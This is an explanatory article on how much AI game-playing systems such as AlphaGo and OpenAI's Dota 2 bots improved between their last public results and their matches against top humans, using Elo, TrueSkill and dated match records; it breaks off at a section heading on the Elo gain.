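# How much AI game-playing systems improve in the weeks and months before public matches

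## What a training window is and how playing strength is measured

Developers of AI systems for strategy games often test them in public matches against leading human players. The games have included chess, Go, poker and video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Outsiders have usually seen some earlier games, or at least a published result, and can judge from these how strong the system was at the time. But the developers keep working until the match, or close to it, so the version that plays is probably stronger. Anyone forecasting the result has to guess how much the system improved in between.

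DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and was due to play Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, in March 2016. In a press release before the match, Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean national Go team, said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo still played as it had against Fan, but that he could not tell how much it had improved since (Google DeepMind, 2016). AlphaGo won by four games to one (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*).

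### Four dates

Measuring how long a system had to improve requires four dates: the last evidence of its strength, the announcement of the match, the day the developers finalized the version that would play, and the match. The *training window* runs from the last evidence to the match. The *public window* is the part of the training window after the announcement.

The training window and the public window can differ a lot in length. DeepMind kept the October games private until 27 January 2016, when news of the March match also came out. AlphaGo's training window was therefore about five months, and its public window was six weeks. This gap is probably typical, since a developer loses little by staying quiet until a system looks ready for a strong opponent. A forecaster who counts only from the announcement then leaves out most of the time the program had to learn.

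The day on which the developers fixed the playing version is the hardest of the four dates to find. DeepMind's press release gives the match dates, the rules and the prize, but no date after which the company could not change the program. Where the date is known, it can be very close to the match. In August 2017 OpenAI brought a program for one-against-one Dota 2 to The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the team finished one version twenty minutes before a professional known as Arteezy arrived to play. The team kept changing the program through the week, so each opponent played a slightly different version. For most purposes, treating the day of the match as the end of training does little harm.

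Calendar time can also overstate the amount of training. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's later system for the full five-against-five game, began training ten months before its match against the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 180 days of that time counted as actual training, because the team had to restart or undo parts of the run.

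### Self-play and search

Many of these systems learn largely by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. OpenAI Five, for example, uses a neural network, a mathematical function with about 159 million adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in what a player can observe of the game and gives a probability for each available action. One set of machines plays games with the network. The latest version plays itself in 80% of the games and an older version in the other 20%, to keep it from losing the ability to beat strategies it has stopped using. Other machines use the recorded play to adjust the parameters so that actions that led to rewards become more likely. The network is rewarded for winning and for smaller successes such as collecting resources. The playing machines load the new parameters about once a minute.

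Self-play doesn't require people to supply the games. OpenAI points out that a program trained on human examples can only be as good as those examples, whereas in self-play the training material improves along with the player. To give the system more practice, a developer needs more computing power or more time. Self-play also leaves saved copies of the system from different dates, which the developer can later play against each other.

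Search takes place during the match. Before each move, the program considers its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, and compares the resulting positions. There are too many possible games to examine them all. Berner and colleagues use figures of around 35 legal moves per turn and about 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go. AlphaGo used one network to pick out the few moves worth examining and another to estimate who was ahead, so it did not have to play each line to the end.

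The difference matters for training windows because a program that searches can play better on faster machines, or with more time on the clock, even if its networks have learned nothing new. OpenAI Five picked each action directly from its network's output, without searching, about seven times a second, so faster machines on match day would not have let it look further ahead.

### What can change before a match

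Training is only one source of gains. Before a match, developers may have:

- trained the same network for longer, which costs nothing but machine time;
- enlarged the network, as OpenAI did in August 2018 when it doubled the main layer of OpenAI Five and took the system from about 44 million parameters to 157 million;
- changed the learning algorithm, or given the network information it did not have before;
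- moved to faster or more numerous machines, which yield more practice games per day and, for a program that searches, a deeper look ahead;
- fixed bugs and filled gaps;
- adapted the system to new rules, whether the two sides agreed on them for the match or the game's publisher changed them.

A program's training can have very specific gaps. On the Monday of the 2017 championship, a professional called Pajkatt beat OpenAI's program in a game by buying an item, the magic wand, unusually early, which had never happened in the program's training. OpenAI added that purchase to the practice games, and the team credits small amounts of coaching like this, together with more self-play, with making the program much stronger by Thursday.

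Rule changes are harder for developers to deal with. Valve, which publishes Dota 2, regularly alters the game's characters, items and map, and OpenAI Five had to switch to a new release eight days before it played the world champions. Berner and colleagues write that this would have been impossible if they had needed to train from scratch. They used a technique they call surgery, which transfers the old network's skill to a network of a different shape or a game with different rules, and they did this more than twenty times in ten months. Some of their changes took help away from the system. In August 2018, for example, they removed several inputs labelled "cheating" in their log.

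So the gain over a training window combines what the system learned and what its developers changed. Extrapolating from past training accounts for those changes only if developers keep making them at the same rate. OpenAI attributed the gains of its 2017 program to every part of the system: new features, better algorithms and larger scale.

### The Elo scale

To add up such gains one needs a unit. The most common is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then the first player's expected score per game is

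expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In games without draws, the expected score is just the probability of winning. Solving for d turns a score p into a rating difference:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The fraction in the brackets is the odds. A player who wins 60% of games has odds of 1.5 to 1. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, and 400 times that is about 70 points. The same steps give the other rows.

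| Expected score | Odds | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 200 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 241 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1,200 |

Elo differences add up, which makes them convenient for measuring progress. OpenAI's program of 11 August 2017 won 60% of its games against the previous day's version, a gain of about 70 points. If it had gained as much again the next day, the formula would put the newest version 141 points above the oldest, with an expected score of 69% against it. This assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more often. Real players do not always fit this assumption, and versions of one program that have mostly practised against each other may fit it even less well when they play people.

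At very high win rates, a small difference in win rate also corresponds to a large difference in Elo. Two players who win 99% and 99.9% of their games against the same opponent are 400 points apart, yet over a hundred games their records differ by about one loss. Estimates of very large Elo gains therefore depend on a few games, or on a chain of comparisons through intermediate versions.

Small samples are a bigger problem than the formula. A 60% score over 100 games is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true advantage of anything from almost nothing to about 145 points. With 10,000 games, the range narrows to between 64 and 77. A developer can play that many games between saved versions of a program. Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo needed little hardware to play, but a lot to train and to run tournaments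 among its versions. Matches against people have far fewer games. If a program beats a professional 5–0, the formula gives no finite answer because the program lost no games. One can say only that an advantage below about 34 points would have produced such a sweep less than one time in twenty.

### TrueSkill and MMR

OpenAI measured its Dota 2 systems with TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft researchers developed for online games, which are often team-based. TrueSkill gives each player a skill estimate and a margin of uncertainty, and updates both after every game. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues assigned a rating of zero to an agent that acts at random and rated each new version against a fixed pool of reference agents. On their scale, a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. The same win rate corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo points, so one TrueSkill point equals roughly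 29 Elo points for pairings near that win rate. The conversion changes for lopsided pairings because the two methods use differently shaped curves to relate rating gaps to win rates.

The team rated every version, including old ones, under the game's final rules, which it points out is a flaw in its rating curve. Early versions had trained under different rules, so they look weaker than they were at the time, which makes the gains look larger. The team suspects this partly explains a bend late in the curve, around when it gave the system a new action and moved to a major update of the game.

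Dota 2 gives human players a matchmaking rating, or MMR, which it uses to pair people of similar strength. According to OpenAI, 15% of players were below 1,500 in 2017, 58% were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500. This makes MMR useful for judging a program that plays a series of human testers, but it is only a rough measure, because people earn it mainly in five-against-five games and OpenAI's 2017 program played one against one. OpenAI listed Sumail as the best one-against-one player, yet his MMR was 8,300, well below Arteezy's 10,000.

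These numbers cannot be compared across settings. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and only when the players have played each other or are linked through common opponents. An Elo rating of 3,000 on a list of Go programs therefore cannot be compared with the same rating on a list of chess players. TrueSkill scores from one-against-one Dota 2 also cannot be compared with those from five-against-five.

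Win rates against an earlier version are somewhat easier to compare across games, since "it beats the version from a month ago 80% of the time" makes sense in any game. But luck matters more in some games than in others. A single hand of poker depends so much on chance that a far better player may win only slightly more often. In Go, a modest edge in skill usually decides the game because it adds up over a hundred moves. The same Elo gain can therefore reflect quite different amounts of learning in different games.

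### Improving, catching up and winning

A match is a poor test of whether a system improved, though people often treat it as one. Suppose a program starts its training window 400 Elo points behind its human opponent and gains 300, enough to score 85% against its earlier version. It is still 100 points behind the opponent and would win about 36% of single games. Its chance of winning a best-of-five match has risen from under 1% to about 25%, but it will probably still lose, and spectators will conclude that the extra months of training did nothing.

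A program can also win without having improved in the previous six months, if it was already stronger than its opponent when its strength was last known. A program that is only as strong as its opponent has an even chance of winning each game and will win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, so a 4–1 score does not by itself prove that the winner was the better player. Measuring improvement requires games between the old and new versions, and comparing the new version with human players requires many games against opponents of known strength.

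## AlphaGo from October 2015 to March 2016: saved versions compared

DeepMind saved the versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and in 2017 it published ratings from a tournament that included both versions. Those ratings give the most direct estimate of how much AlphaGo improved in the five months between the two matches. The gain was about 600 Elo points, though this estimate depends a good deal on how DeepMind set the scale.

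### Five months, mostly in private

Fan played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. The referee, Toby Manning, writes in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that DeepMind had him sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him what the job was. Fan and AlphaGo played two games a day. In the morning game, each side had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds a move. In the afternoon game, they had only the overtime periods.

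AlphaGo won all five morning games but only three of the five in the afternoon. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Fan had chosen the conditions and that the two sides had agreed beforehand that only the morning games would decide the match. Fortune (2016) and other outlets therefore gave the score as 5–0.

AlphaGo's two losses to Fan make it possible to estimate its strength, because a clean sweep gives no finite Elo difference. Eight wins in ten games correspond to a lead of 241 points, which would put AlphaGo at 3,149, given Fan's rating of 2,908. DeepMind calculated a rating of 3,140 by combining the ten games with a tournament among Go programs.

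The games also contained visible errors. In one, AlphaGo gave away a very large corner and played a move Manning calls "particularly crass", but Fan then overreached and lost. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the first four games, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but could not tell by how much, and she doubted it was ready for the world's top professionals.

*Nature* received DeepMind's paper on 11 November 2015, accepted it on 5 January 2016 and released it on 27 January. The match with Lee Sedol began on 9 March, 152 days after Fan's last game. The public learned of the system on day 110 of this training window, when 72% of it had passed. The paper was with the journal for half of the window, so DeepMind was not necessarily hiding anything from Lee.

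DeepMind kept working on AlphaGo through the remaining six weeks. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in October, announced the paper to an online group of Go programmers and apologised for slow replies because he was very busy preparing AlphaGo for the match. One reader asked when AlphaGo would gain another 400 Elo points.

In the match against Lee, each player had two hours and three 60-second overtime periods. Hassabis records that AlphaGo won on 9, 10 and 12 March, lost on 13 March and won the final game on 15 March.

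### Ratings for three versions

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported the tournament in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without any human games. Every program in the tournament had five seconds a move. The researchers call the earlier versions AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals by January 2017.

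| Version | Opponents | Hardware | Elo rating | Gain | Months | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 595 | 5 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | Professionals online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 1,119 | 10 | 112 |

AlphaGo Lee's lead of 595 Elo points over the version from five months earlier means an expected score of about 97%, or roughly one loss in thirty games. The next gain was nearly twice as large but took about twice as long, so the monthly rate of improvement hardly changed.

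The second rate depends on the date of the copy that DeepMind tested. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) also uses the name Master for the version that beat Ke Jie in May 2017. If the tournament used a copy from that month, the interval was fourteen months and the rate was about 80 points a month.

DeepMind's first estimate of the gain up to March 2016 was much larger. In a London lecture soon after the Seoul match, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, reportedly put the version that played Lee at an Elo rating of about 4,500, some 1,360 points above the October version. The Korean site 세상의모든계산기 (2016) relayed the report in *알파고 ELO Rating 이 4500??*. DeepMind warned in its slides from the period that the ratings came from self-play results.

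For the 2017 ratings, Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan and Lee, because without them the figures were "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". AlphaGo Lee's new rating was 3,739, which left less than half the gain calculated from DeepMind's internal games alone.

The lower figure fits the human results reasonably well. AlphaGo won 80% of its games against Fan, counting all ten, and 80% against Lee. If its margin over both was the same, it improved by the difference between their ratings. A table in the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* puts Fan at about 3,000 and Lee at about 3,600, a difference of about 600 points. This is only a consistency check, because the same matches helped to set the scale. Five games are also too few for a precise estimate. A 4–1 score is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rating anywhere from 160 points below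 Lee's to about 900 above it.

If the ratings are accurate, the October version would have won about 7% of its games against a player rated 3,600 and had a 0.3% chance of winning at least three out of five. The March version would have won 69% of its games and had an 82% chance of winning at least three out of five. These figures suggest that Yoo Changhyuk was right to say Lee would easily beat the October version.

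The evidence from games against humans is weaker for Master's rating. A program that leads its opponents by less than about 516 points will win 60 games in a row less than one time in twenty. Master's 60 straight wins against opponents rated near 3,600 therefore support a rating of at least about 4,100, which is about 375 points above AlphaGo Lee. The other 740 points of the second gain come from games between programs.

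### Handicap stones

Go players traditionally measure a gap in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even. DeepMind compared its saved versions this way, and Silver gave the results at a forum in Wuzhen, China, during the match with Ke Jie. Andy Okun, who reported from the event, writes that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

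Silver warned that these stones do not necessarily convert into human handicaps. Professionals at the event suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may let its opponent catch up. Ke Jie had lost the first game the day before by only half a point, and Okun attributes that margin to the same habit. If so, a close score in an AlphaGo game is weak evidence that the players were close in strength.

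DeepMind's 2016 paper allows a rough conversion of handicap stones into Elo points. In its tournament, a four-stone handicap raised the rating of the program Crazy Stone by 597 points, of Zen by 525 and of Pachi by 458. That is 115 to 150 points a stone, or roughly 340 to 450 for three. Silver and colleagues also equate one amateur rank on the KGS Go server with about 230 points. Since players one rank apart usually play with a one-stone handicap, three stones would be worth about 690. AlphaGo Lee's gain of 595 points lies between the two estimates, so the handicap results and the ratings agree about as well as one could expect.

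Elo and handicap stones give different pictures of the pace. Master led AlphaGo Lee by three stones, the same as AlphaGo Lee's lead over the October 2015 version, though the Elo gap was nearly twice as wide. Measured in stones, AlphaGo improved half as fast per month after the Seoul match as before it. A stone may be worth more Elo among stronger players, who are less likely to waste an advantage. A commenter in the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* similarly argues that at such a level even a fraction of a stone may mark a significant difference in skill. Whether the rate of improvement looks steady depends on the scale, which matters to anyone extrapolating from "about 115 points a month".

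### What DeepMind changed before the Lee match

AlphaGo Lee was similar to its predecessor in most respects. The Methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper lists three differences: one network had better training data, the networks were larger and trained for longer, and the program ran on new hardware.

The training data was for the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained the first value network to predict the winners of games that the policy network, which proposes moves, played against itself without any search. A policy network on its own is a much weaker player than AlphaGo. In the 2016 tests, the policy network trained only on human games had a rating of 1,517 by itself, compared with 2,890 for the complete program on one machine. The version that generated the training games beat that network more than 80% of the time, which still puts it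 about 1,100 points below the complete program.

A value network trained in this way learns to predict who wins when fairly weak players finish the game. Before the Lee match, DeepMind instead trained it on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, so its estimates reflected stronger play. The better value network made AlphaGo stronger, and DeepMind trained the next value network on the stronger AlphaGo's games. Silver and colleagues write that the team repeated this cycle several times, and describe it as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero.

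According to the published training times, the October version took around three weeks to learn from human games on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). Reinforcement learning for the policy network took a day, and training the value network took a week. A full training pass therefore took about a month, so DeepMind had time for several in the five months between October and March. After the announcement on 27 January, it had time for one full pass or a few more rounds on the value network alone. Much of the gain probably came before the announcement, but DeepMind published no ratings for the versions in between.

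The networks also grew. Each layer of the policy network had 192 filters (small pattern detectors applied across the board) in October and 256 in March. DeepMind had already tested a policy network of the larger size for the 2016 paper. Playing without search, it won 67% of games against the smaller one. Inside the full program it won only 55%, equivalent to 35 Elo points, because it took 7.1 milliseconds to evaluate a position, compared with 4.8 for the smaller network, and the program could therefore examine fewer positions in the same time.

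In the same tests, the trade-off was clearer when DeepMind had the larger network look at each position in all eight rotations and reflections and average the answers. This improved its predictions of expert moves, but each evaluation then took 55 milliseconds, and the full program won only 5% of its games. Larger networks are therefore worth more on faster machines, which were the third change.

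### How much the hardware contributed

AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, instead of the 176 GPUs used against Fan. According to accounts from 2016, the program used about as much computing power against Lee as against Fan, and one press report listed 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. DeepMind's 2017 hardware list contradicts that count. The press may have taken the figure of 280 from DeepMind's 2016 paper, where the largest set-up in the scaling test had 280 GPUs.

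Whether computing power was "similar" depends on how it is measured. The number of chips fell by almost three-quarters, and a chart from Silver and Hassabis shows the hardware's power rating falling by about as much, from over 40,000 to roughly 10,000 watts. But according to the AlphaGo Zero paper, the TPUs were meant to let the program evaluate its networks faster during search. Describing the computing power as similar obscures the fact that the program that played Lee had larger networks and faster chips to run them.

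The 2016 paper allows a rough estimate of how much speed mattered. DeepMind ran the same program on a single machine with 8 GPUs and on a cluster with 176, and its rating rose from 2,890 to 3,140. That is 250 points for 22 times as many GPUs, or about 56 points per doubling. At that rate, hardware ten times as fast would have added fewer than 200 of the 595 points gained by March. The TPUs could have contributed more, since a cluster loses time coordinating its machines and a faster chip doesn't. Still, most of the gain probably came from the networks.

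Okun reports that Master ran on one machine and used a tenth of the computation AlphaGo Lee did, so faster hardware during the game cannot explain Master's lead.

The tournament compared programs together with their machines. This comparison is useful for forecasting a match, because the human opponent faces both. But measuring how much the system learned would require running AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee on the same hardware. Further tests, with one change at a time, would be needed to separate the effects of better training games, larger networks and longer training.

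DeepMind did run tests of that kind on changes made after the Lee match. The team trained four networks on the same set of games and gave them all the same search. Using a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Master used both changes. Together they could account for all of its 1,119-point gain, although their effects may not be exactly the same in a program trained differently. No comparable breakdown exists for the gain between October and March.

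The short time limit is a smaller concern. Five seconds a move is much less time than two hours a game, and one version might benefit more than another from extra time. One pair of programs played under both conditions. AlphaGo Zero's final version led Master by 327 points in the five-second tournament, and it won a 100-game match with two-hour limits by 89 to 11, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points. The difference between the two leads is smaller than the uncertainty in a 100-game match. This gives no sign that fast games badly distort the ratings, though it may not apply to AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, which ran on different kinds of chips from each other.

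### Game 4

Lee won the game on 13 March, after he had already lost the match. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee, playing white, then made move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo responded with a mistake. It resigned after move 180.

A program with a 69% chance of winning each game will lose at least once in five games 84% of the time, so AlphaGo's one loss is not surprising. It differs from ordinary bad luck because commentators could point to a particular failure, and AlphaGo appeared to make a similar error in game 5, at move 48, also in the middle of the board. AlphaGo had to recover over a long and difficult endgame before Lee resigned after 280 moves.

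AlphaGo's search method suggests how a gap like this can survive months of improvement. The program spends more of its search on moves that its policy network considers likely, and it examines very unlikely moves only briefly unless the early results are good. If an opponent finds a strong move of that sort, AlphaGo may have hardly searched the positions that follow. Games against older versions would seldom reveal the problem, because AlphaGo Fan chose its moves in much the same way and would rarely have played the moves that AlphaGo Lee neglected. AlphaGo Lee could therefore have an expected score of 97% against AlphaGo Fan and still have a serious weakness against a creative human player.

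After the match, DeepMind investigated AlphaGo's loss in game 4. By late June 2016 a rumour had spread that AlphaGo could already give a four-stone handicap to the version that played Lee, and the forum user wineandgolover asked others to check it in the thread *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?* Other users pointed to a slide from a DeepMind talk, which put the current version ahead of the one from March but "definitely not four stones". They also relayed a listener's report of a lecture in which Huang said the team had solved the problem from game 4.

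Some later work aimed directly at gaps of this kind. *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge (Demis Hassabis)* (Uberdude, 2017) contains notes from a talk Hassabis gave in Cambridge in March 2017. According to the notes, DeepMind built an "anti-AlphaGo" after the Lee match to choose moves that AlphaGo did not explore, so that training would cover positions ordinary self-play had missed. By the time of the talk, AlphaGo no longer made the mistake from game 4, though Uberdude did not know whether the anti-AlphaGo was the reason.

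## OpenAI's Dota 2 systems from 2017 to 2019: dated tests against human players

OpenAI tested its Dota 2 systems against people of known rank every few weeks or months and later published the dates. This record has far fewer games than DeepMind's tournament among versions of AlphaGo, and the opponents and rules kept changing. But the tests measure strength against people, including in the periods between the famous matches. In 2017 a one-against-one program went from its first win over a semi-professional to beating leading professionals in about a month. A five-player system lost to professionals in August 2018, beat a professional team in private six weeks later and beat the world champions in April 2019.

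### The game

In standard Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player picks a character, called a hero, from a pool of 117 and controls it for the whole game, which usually lasts about 45 minutes. Weak computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make their hero stronger. A team can see only the parts of the map near its units and buildings.

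Some tournaments also include one-against-one games, with a single hero on each side. OpenAI started with these.

### The one-against-one program in 2017

OpenAI published this log on 16 August 2017, five days after the last match in it. The figures in brackets are the opponents' matchmaking ratings (MMR).

| Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A scripted hero in a simplified setting | First signs of learning |
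| 8 May | Tester (1,500) | Tester says he is improving faster than the program |
| Early June | Tester (1,500) | Program beats him |
| 30 June | Tester (3,000) | Program wins most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester (7,500) | Program barely gets its first win |
| 7 August | Blitz, former professional (6,200) | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, professional (8,500) | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C, professional (8,900) | 3–0 |
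| 9 August | Arteezy, professional (10,000) | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, professional (8,300) | 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, former world champion (7,300) | 2–0 |

In early June the program beat a player who ranked below about 85% of players. Five weeks later it won a game against a semi-professional in the top 0.01%. It took another month to beat professionals, although their matchmaking ratings (MMR) were not much higher than the semi-professional's. But MMR is only a rough guide to one-on-one skill.

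The first win on 8 July also makes the program look stronger than it was. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, say that after that win the program lost a series of games to the same tester. By the week before the tournament it was beating him consistently, but he was on holiday and playing on a poor laptop, so Brockman gave those results little weight. The team knew that the program's TrueSkill rating was rising but did not know how it would do against a professional.

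OpenAI (2018) later put semi-professional play at about 70 TrueSkill points and its best one-against-one program at 90. This suggests a gain of roughly 580 Elo over the month, if the conversion from TrueSkill to Elo for OpenAI's later five-player system also holds for the one-against-one game. The true gain could be a few hundred Elo higher or lower, because OpenAI has not published a conversion for the one-against-one game and its best version may date from after the tournament.

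The TrueSkill curve for the whole project was close to a straight line. Brockman says some points came from training the same experiment for longer, but many came from new ideas, such as adding a feature or removing a component the program didn't need. The first agent, in March, beat scripted opponents but got confused by humans. The program began to beat people after the team randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level in the practice games. When a tester later found a way to beat it consistently, the team increased the variation and he started to lose.

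### The last five days

Two weeks before The International, OpenAI's Dota 2 team put all its computing power into one large experiment. The team expected to leave the experiment alone, since its tools were designed to train a program from scratch and test it two weeks later.

Pajkatt beat the program with an early magic wand on Monday 7 August, and the team changed its plan. The wand stores charges and then restores health, which led the program to misjudge the fight. The team also noticed that the program received no information about an opponent teleporting away, which a human player can see. Several members stayed up that night to alter the experiment while it was running. They checked every line because they would have had no time to start again if they introduced a bug.

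On Wednesday at 1 p.m., the semi-professional tester reported that the new version was broken because it took needless damage from the first wave of creeps. When he moved in to punish it, he lost. He lost five times before he worked out how to exploit the habit. The program had learned to look weak, which drew opponents into attacking too early. The team combined two versions, using Monday's for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished twenty minutes before the arrival of Arteezy, who was due at 4 p.m.

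This combined version beat Arteezy three times. After three more hours of self-play, the new version had learned to stop baiting. The team then tested it on its own, and it beat him too.

After Arteezy's games, an update to the part of the program that blocks creeps added one TrueSkill point, and further training added two more before Sumail's match on Thursday. Sidor says that the program was repeatedly too weak to beat the next day's professional until the team downloaded the newest parameters. He could not have known this in every case, because each professional played mostly against the newest version.

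Sumail is an exception. He lost all six games against the version of 10 August and won two of three against the version of 9 August. If the two versions had been equally strong, there would have been about an 8% chance that both his wins came against the older one. He also seems to have played the older version second, after six games of practice. His results therefore suggest that the program improved overnight but don't establish it.

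In the other daily comparison, the 11 August program won 60% of games against the previous day's version, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. At that rate, the estimated 580-point gain would have taken just over a week instead of a month. The last days may have been unusually productive because the whole team was working on the program and a professional was exposing its weaknesses almost every day. A new version may also improve more against its immediate predecessor than against people.

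OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement on the day of the Dendi match, describes the program as undefeated against many top professionals that week and does not mention the game Pajkatt won. Visitors to the tournament later found several reliable ways to beat the program.

### OpenAI Five, June to August 2018

OpenAI announced its five-player system, OpenAI Five, on 25 June 2018. It planned a public match for 5 August and hoped to beat professionals at The International later that month. The announcement gave results for three earlier versions:

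- The version of 23 April was the first to beat OpenAI's scripted program.
- The version of 15 May won one game and lost one against OpenAI's best employee team, whose MMR of 2,500 was slightly below the median.
- The version of 6 June won all its games against the employees, a team from Valve, and a group of stronger players who had never played together. It also won two of its first three games against an amateur team and against a semi-professional team at the 99th percentile.

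The system went from median to roughly semi-professional level in 22 days, though in a much simpler version of the game. Both sides used the same five heroes, and nobody could use wards, which reveal part of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful neutral monster.

OpenAI lifted those restrictions for the August match, which it called the Benchmark. Under OpenAI's rules, each team could choose from 18 heroes. The developers also increased the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which is closer to a human's, and said they had seen no change in how it played. One large difference from the normal game remained: each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop, whereas a normal team shares one that opponents can kill.

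The human team at the Benchmark was at the 99.95th percentile, and four of its five members had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reports that OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. It lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. The system estimated its chance of winning that game at 2.9% at the start, so the loss is weak evidence of how strong the system was.

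The Benchmark took place 60 days after the 6 June version and 41 days after the match became public. Over those 60 days, the system reached a higher level against human players while learning a harder version of the game. But its opponents at the Benchmark were still weaker than the best professional teams.

### Two losses at The International

OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, one of the 18 teams at The International, on 22 August 2018, and to a team of famous Chinese players the next day. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the system had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

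The opponents were much better than at the Benchmark 17 days earlier, a third party chose the heroes instead of letting the system pick its own, and each team now had a single courier that could die. The courier change mattered because OpenAI Five's style relied on a constant supply of healing items, which let its heroes keep attacking when human players would have had to retreat.

The system had little time to adapt to playing with one courier. OpenAI wrote on 23 August that it had started training with one courier six days earlier. Berner and colleagues, in their list of changes, date the switch to 18 August, four days before the first game. The team had moved to a new release of Dota 2 the day before that. It also kept changing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's parameters, hoping for a surprise improvement. Berner and colleagues list this among the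 project's "bloopers" and conclude that people under time pressure are bad at choosing such settings.

OpenAI expected the courier change to weaken the system temporarily but did not believe it had caused the losses. It blamed too little training, remaining bugs and the parts of the system that still followed hand-written rules. A private match played before the rules changed supports this view. On 9 August, four days after the Benchmark, OpenAI Five won one game and lost two against Team Secret, a leading professional team, using the old couriers and heroes it had picked itself.

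Three games against one team are too few to show how much the courier change weakened the system. Nobody published a direct comparison of its strength just before and just after the switch. The two defeats on stage are also weak evidence of how far it was behind its opponents, because a system with a 50% chance of winning each game would lose both a quarter of the time.

### From the losses to OG

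OpenAI Five next played in public on 13 April 2019, when it beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, 2–0. Berner and colleagues list the private matches OpenAI played in the 233 days between the two public appearances.

| Date | Opponent | Setting | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 |
| 22 August | paiN Gaming | Public | 0–1 |
| 23 August | Chinese all-stars | Public | 0–1 |
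| 5 October | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 |
| 1 February | Alliance | Private | 3–0 |
| 13 April | OG | Public | 2–0 |

The Lithium match came 43 days after the second loss at The International. Two of its three games used the line-ups from that tournament, and all three used the same major release of Dota 2. Two of the wins took more than 48 minutes, so they may have been close. By February the system was beating Alliance in 17 to 32 minutes.

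OpenAI's system had beaten professional teams ten times in a row before it played OG, but outsiders learned of these wins only at that match. Anyone forecasting the match from public evidence therefore had to rely on the system's two defeats in August.

OpenAI Five won one of its five games against professional teams in August 2018 and all twelve after that. If its strength had not changed and its opponents had all been equally good, the chance of all four losses falling in the first five games would have been about 1 in 480, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Winning one game in five corresponds to a rating 241 Elo points below the opponents. A system rated less than about 219 points above its opponents would win twelve straight games less than one time in twenty. Together, these figures suggest a gain of more than 450 points, but the August figure comes from only five games.

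The opponents differed in strength. In his speech before the match, *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Brockman said OG was on another level from the teams the system had faced before. But OG had failed to qualify for any major tournament that season, according to Rondina's *OpenAI Five return to face reigning Dota 2 champions OG*, and Irpan, an outside researcher writing just after the match, found it ranked eleventh in the world. Irpan thought this made little difference, because a system that has reached semi-professional level mostly needs more training to reach the top.

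The format may have helped the system too. OG had to pick from 17 heroes instead of 117. OpenAI had announced rules similar to those of The International, except that this time the system chose its own heroes. After OG's first pick in the opening game, the system's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%. If that estimate was reasonable, the system gained part of its advantage before play began.

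### The gain in Elo
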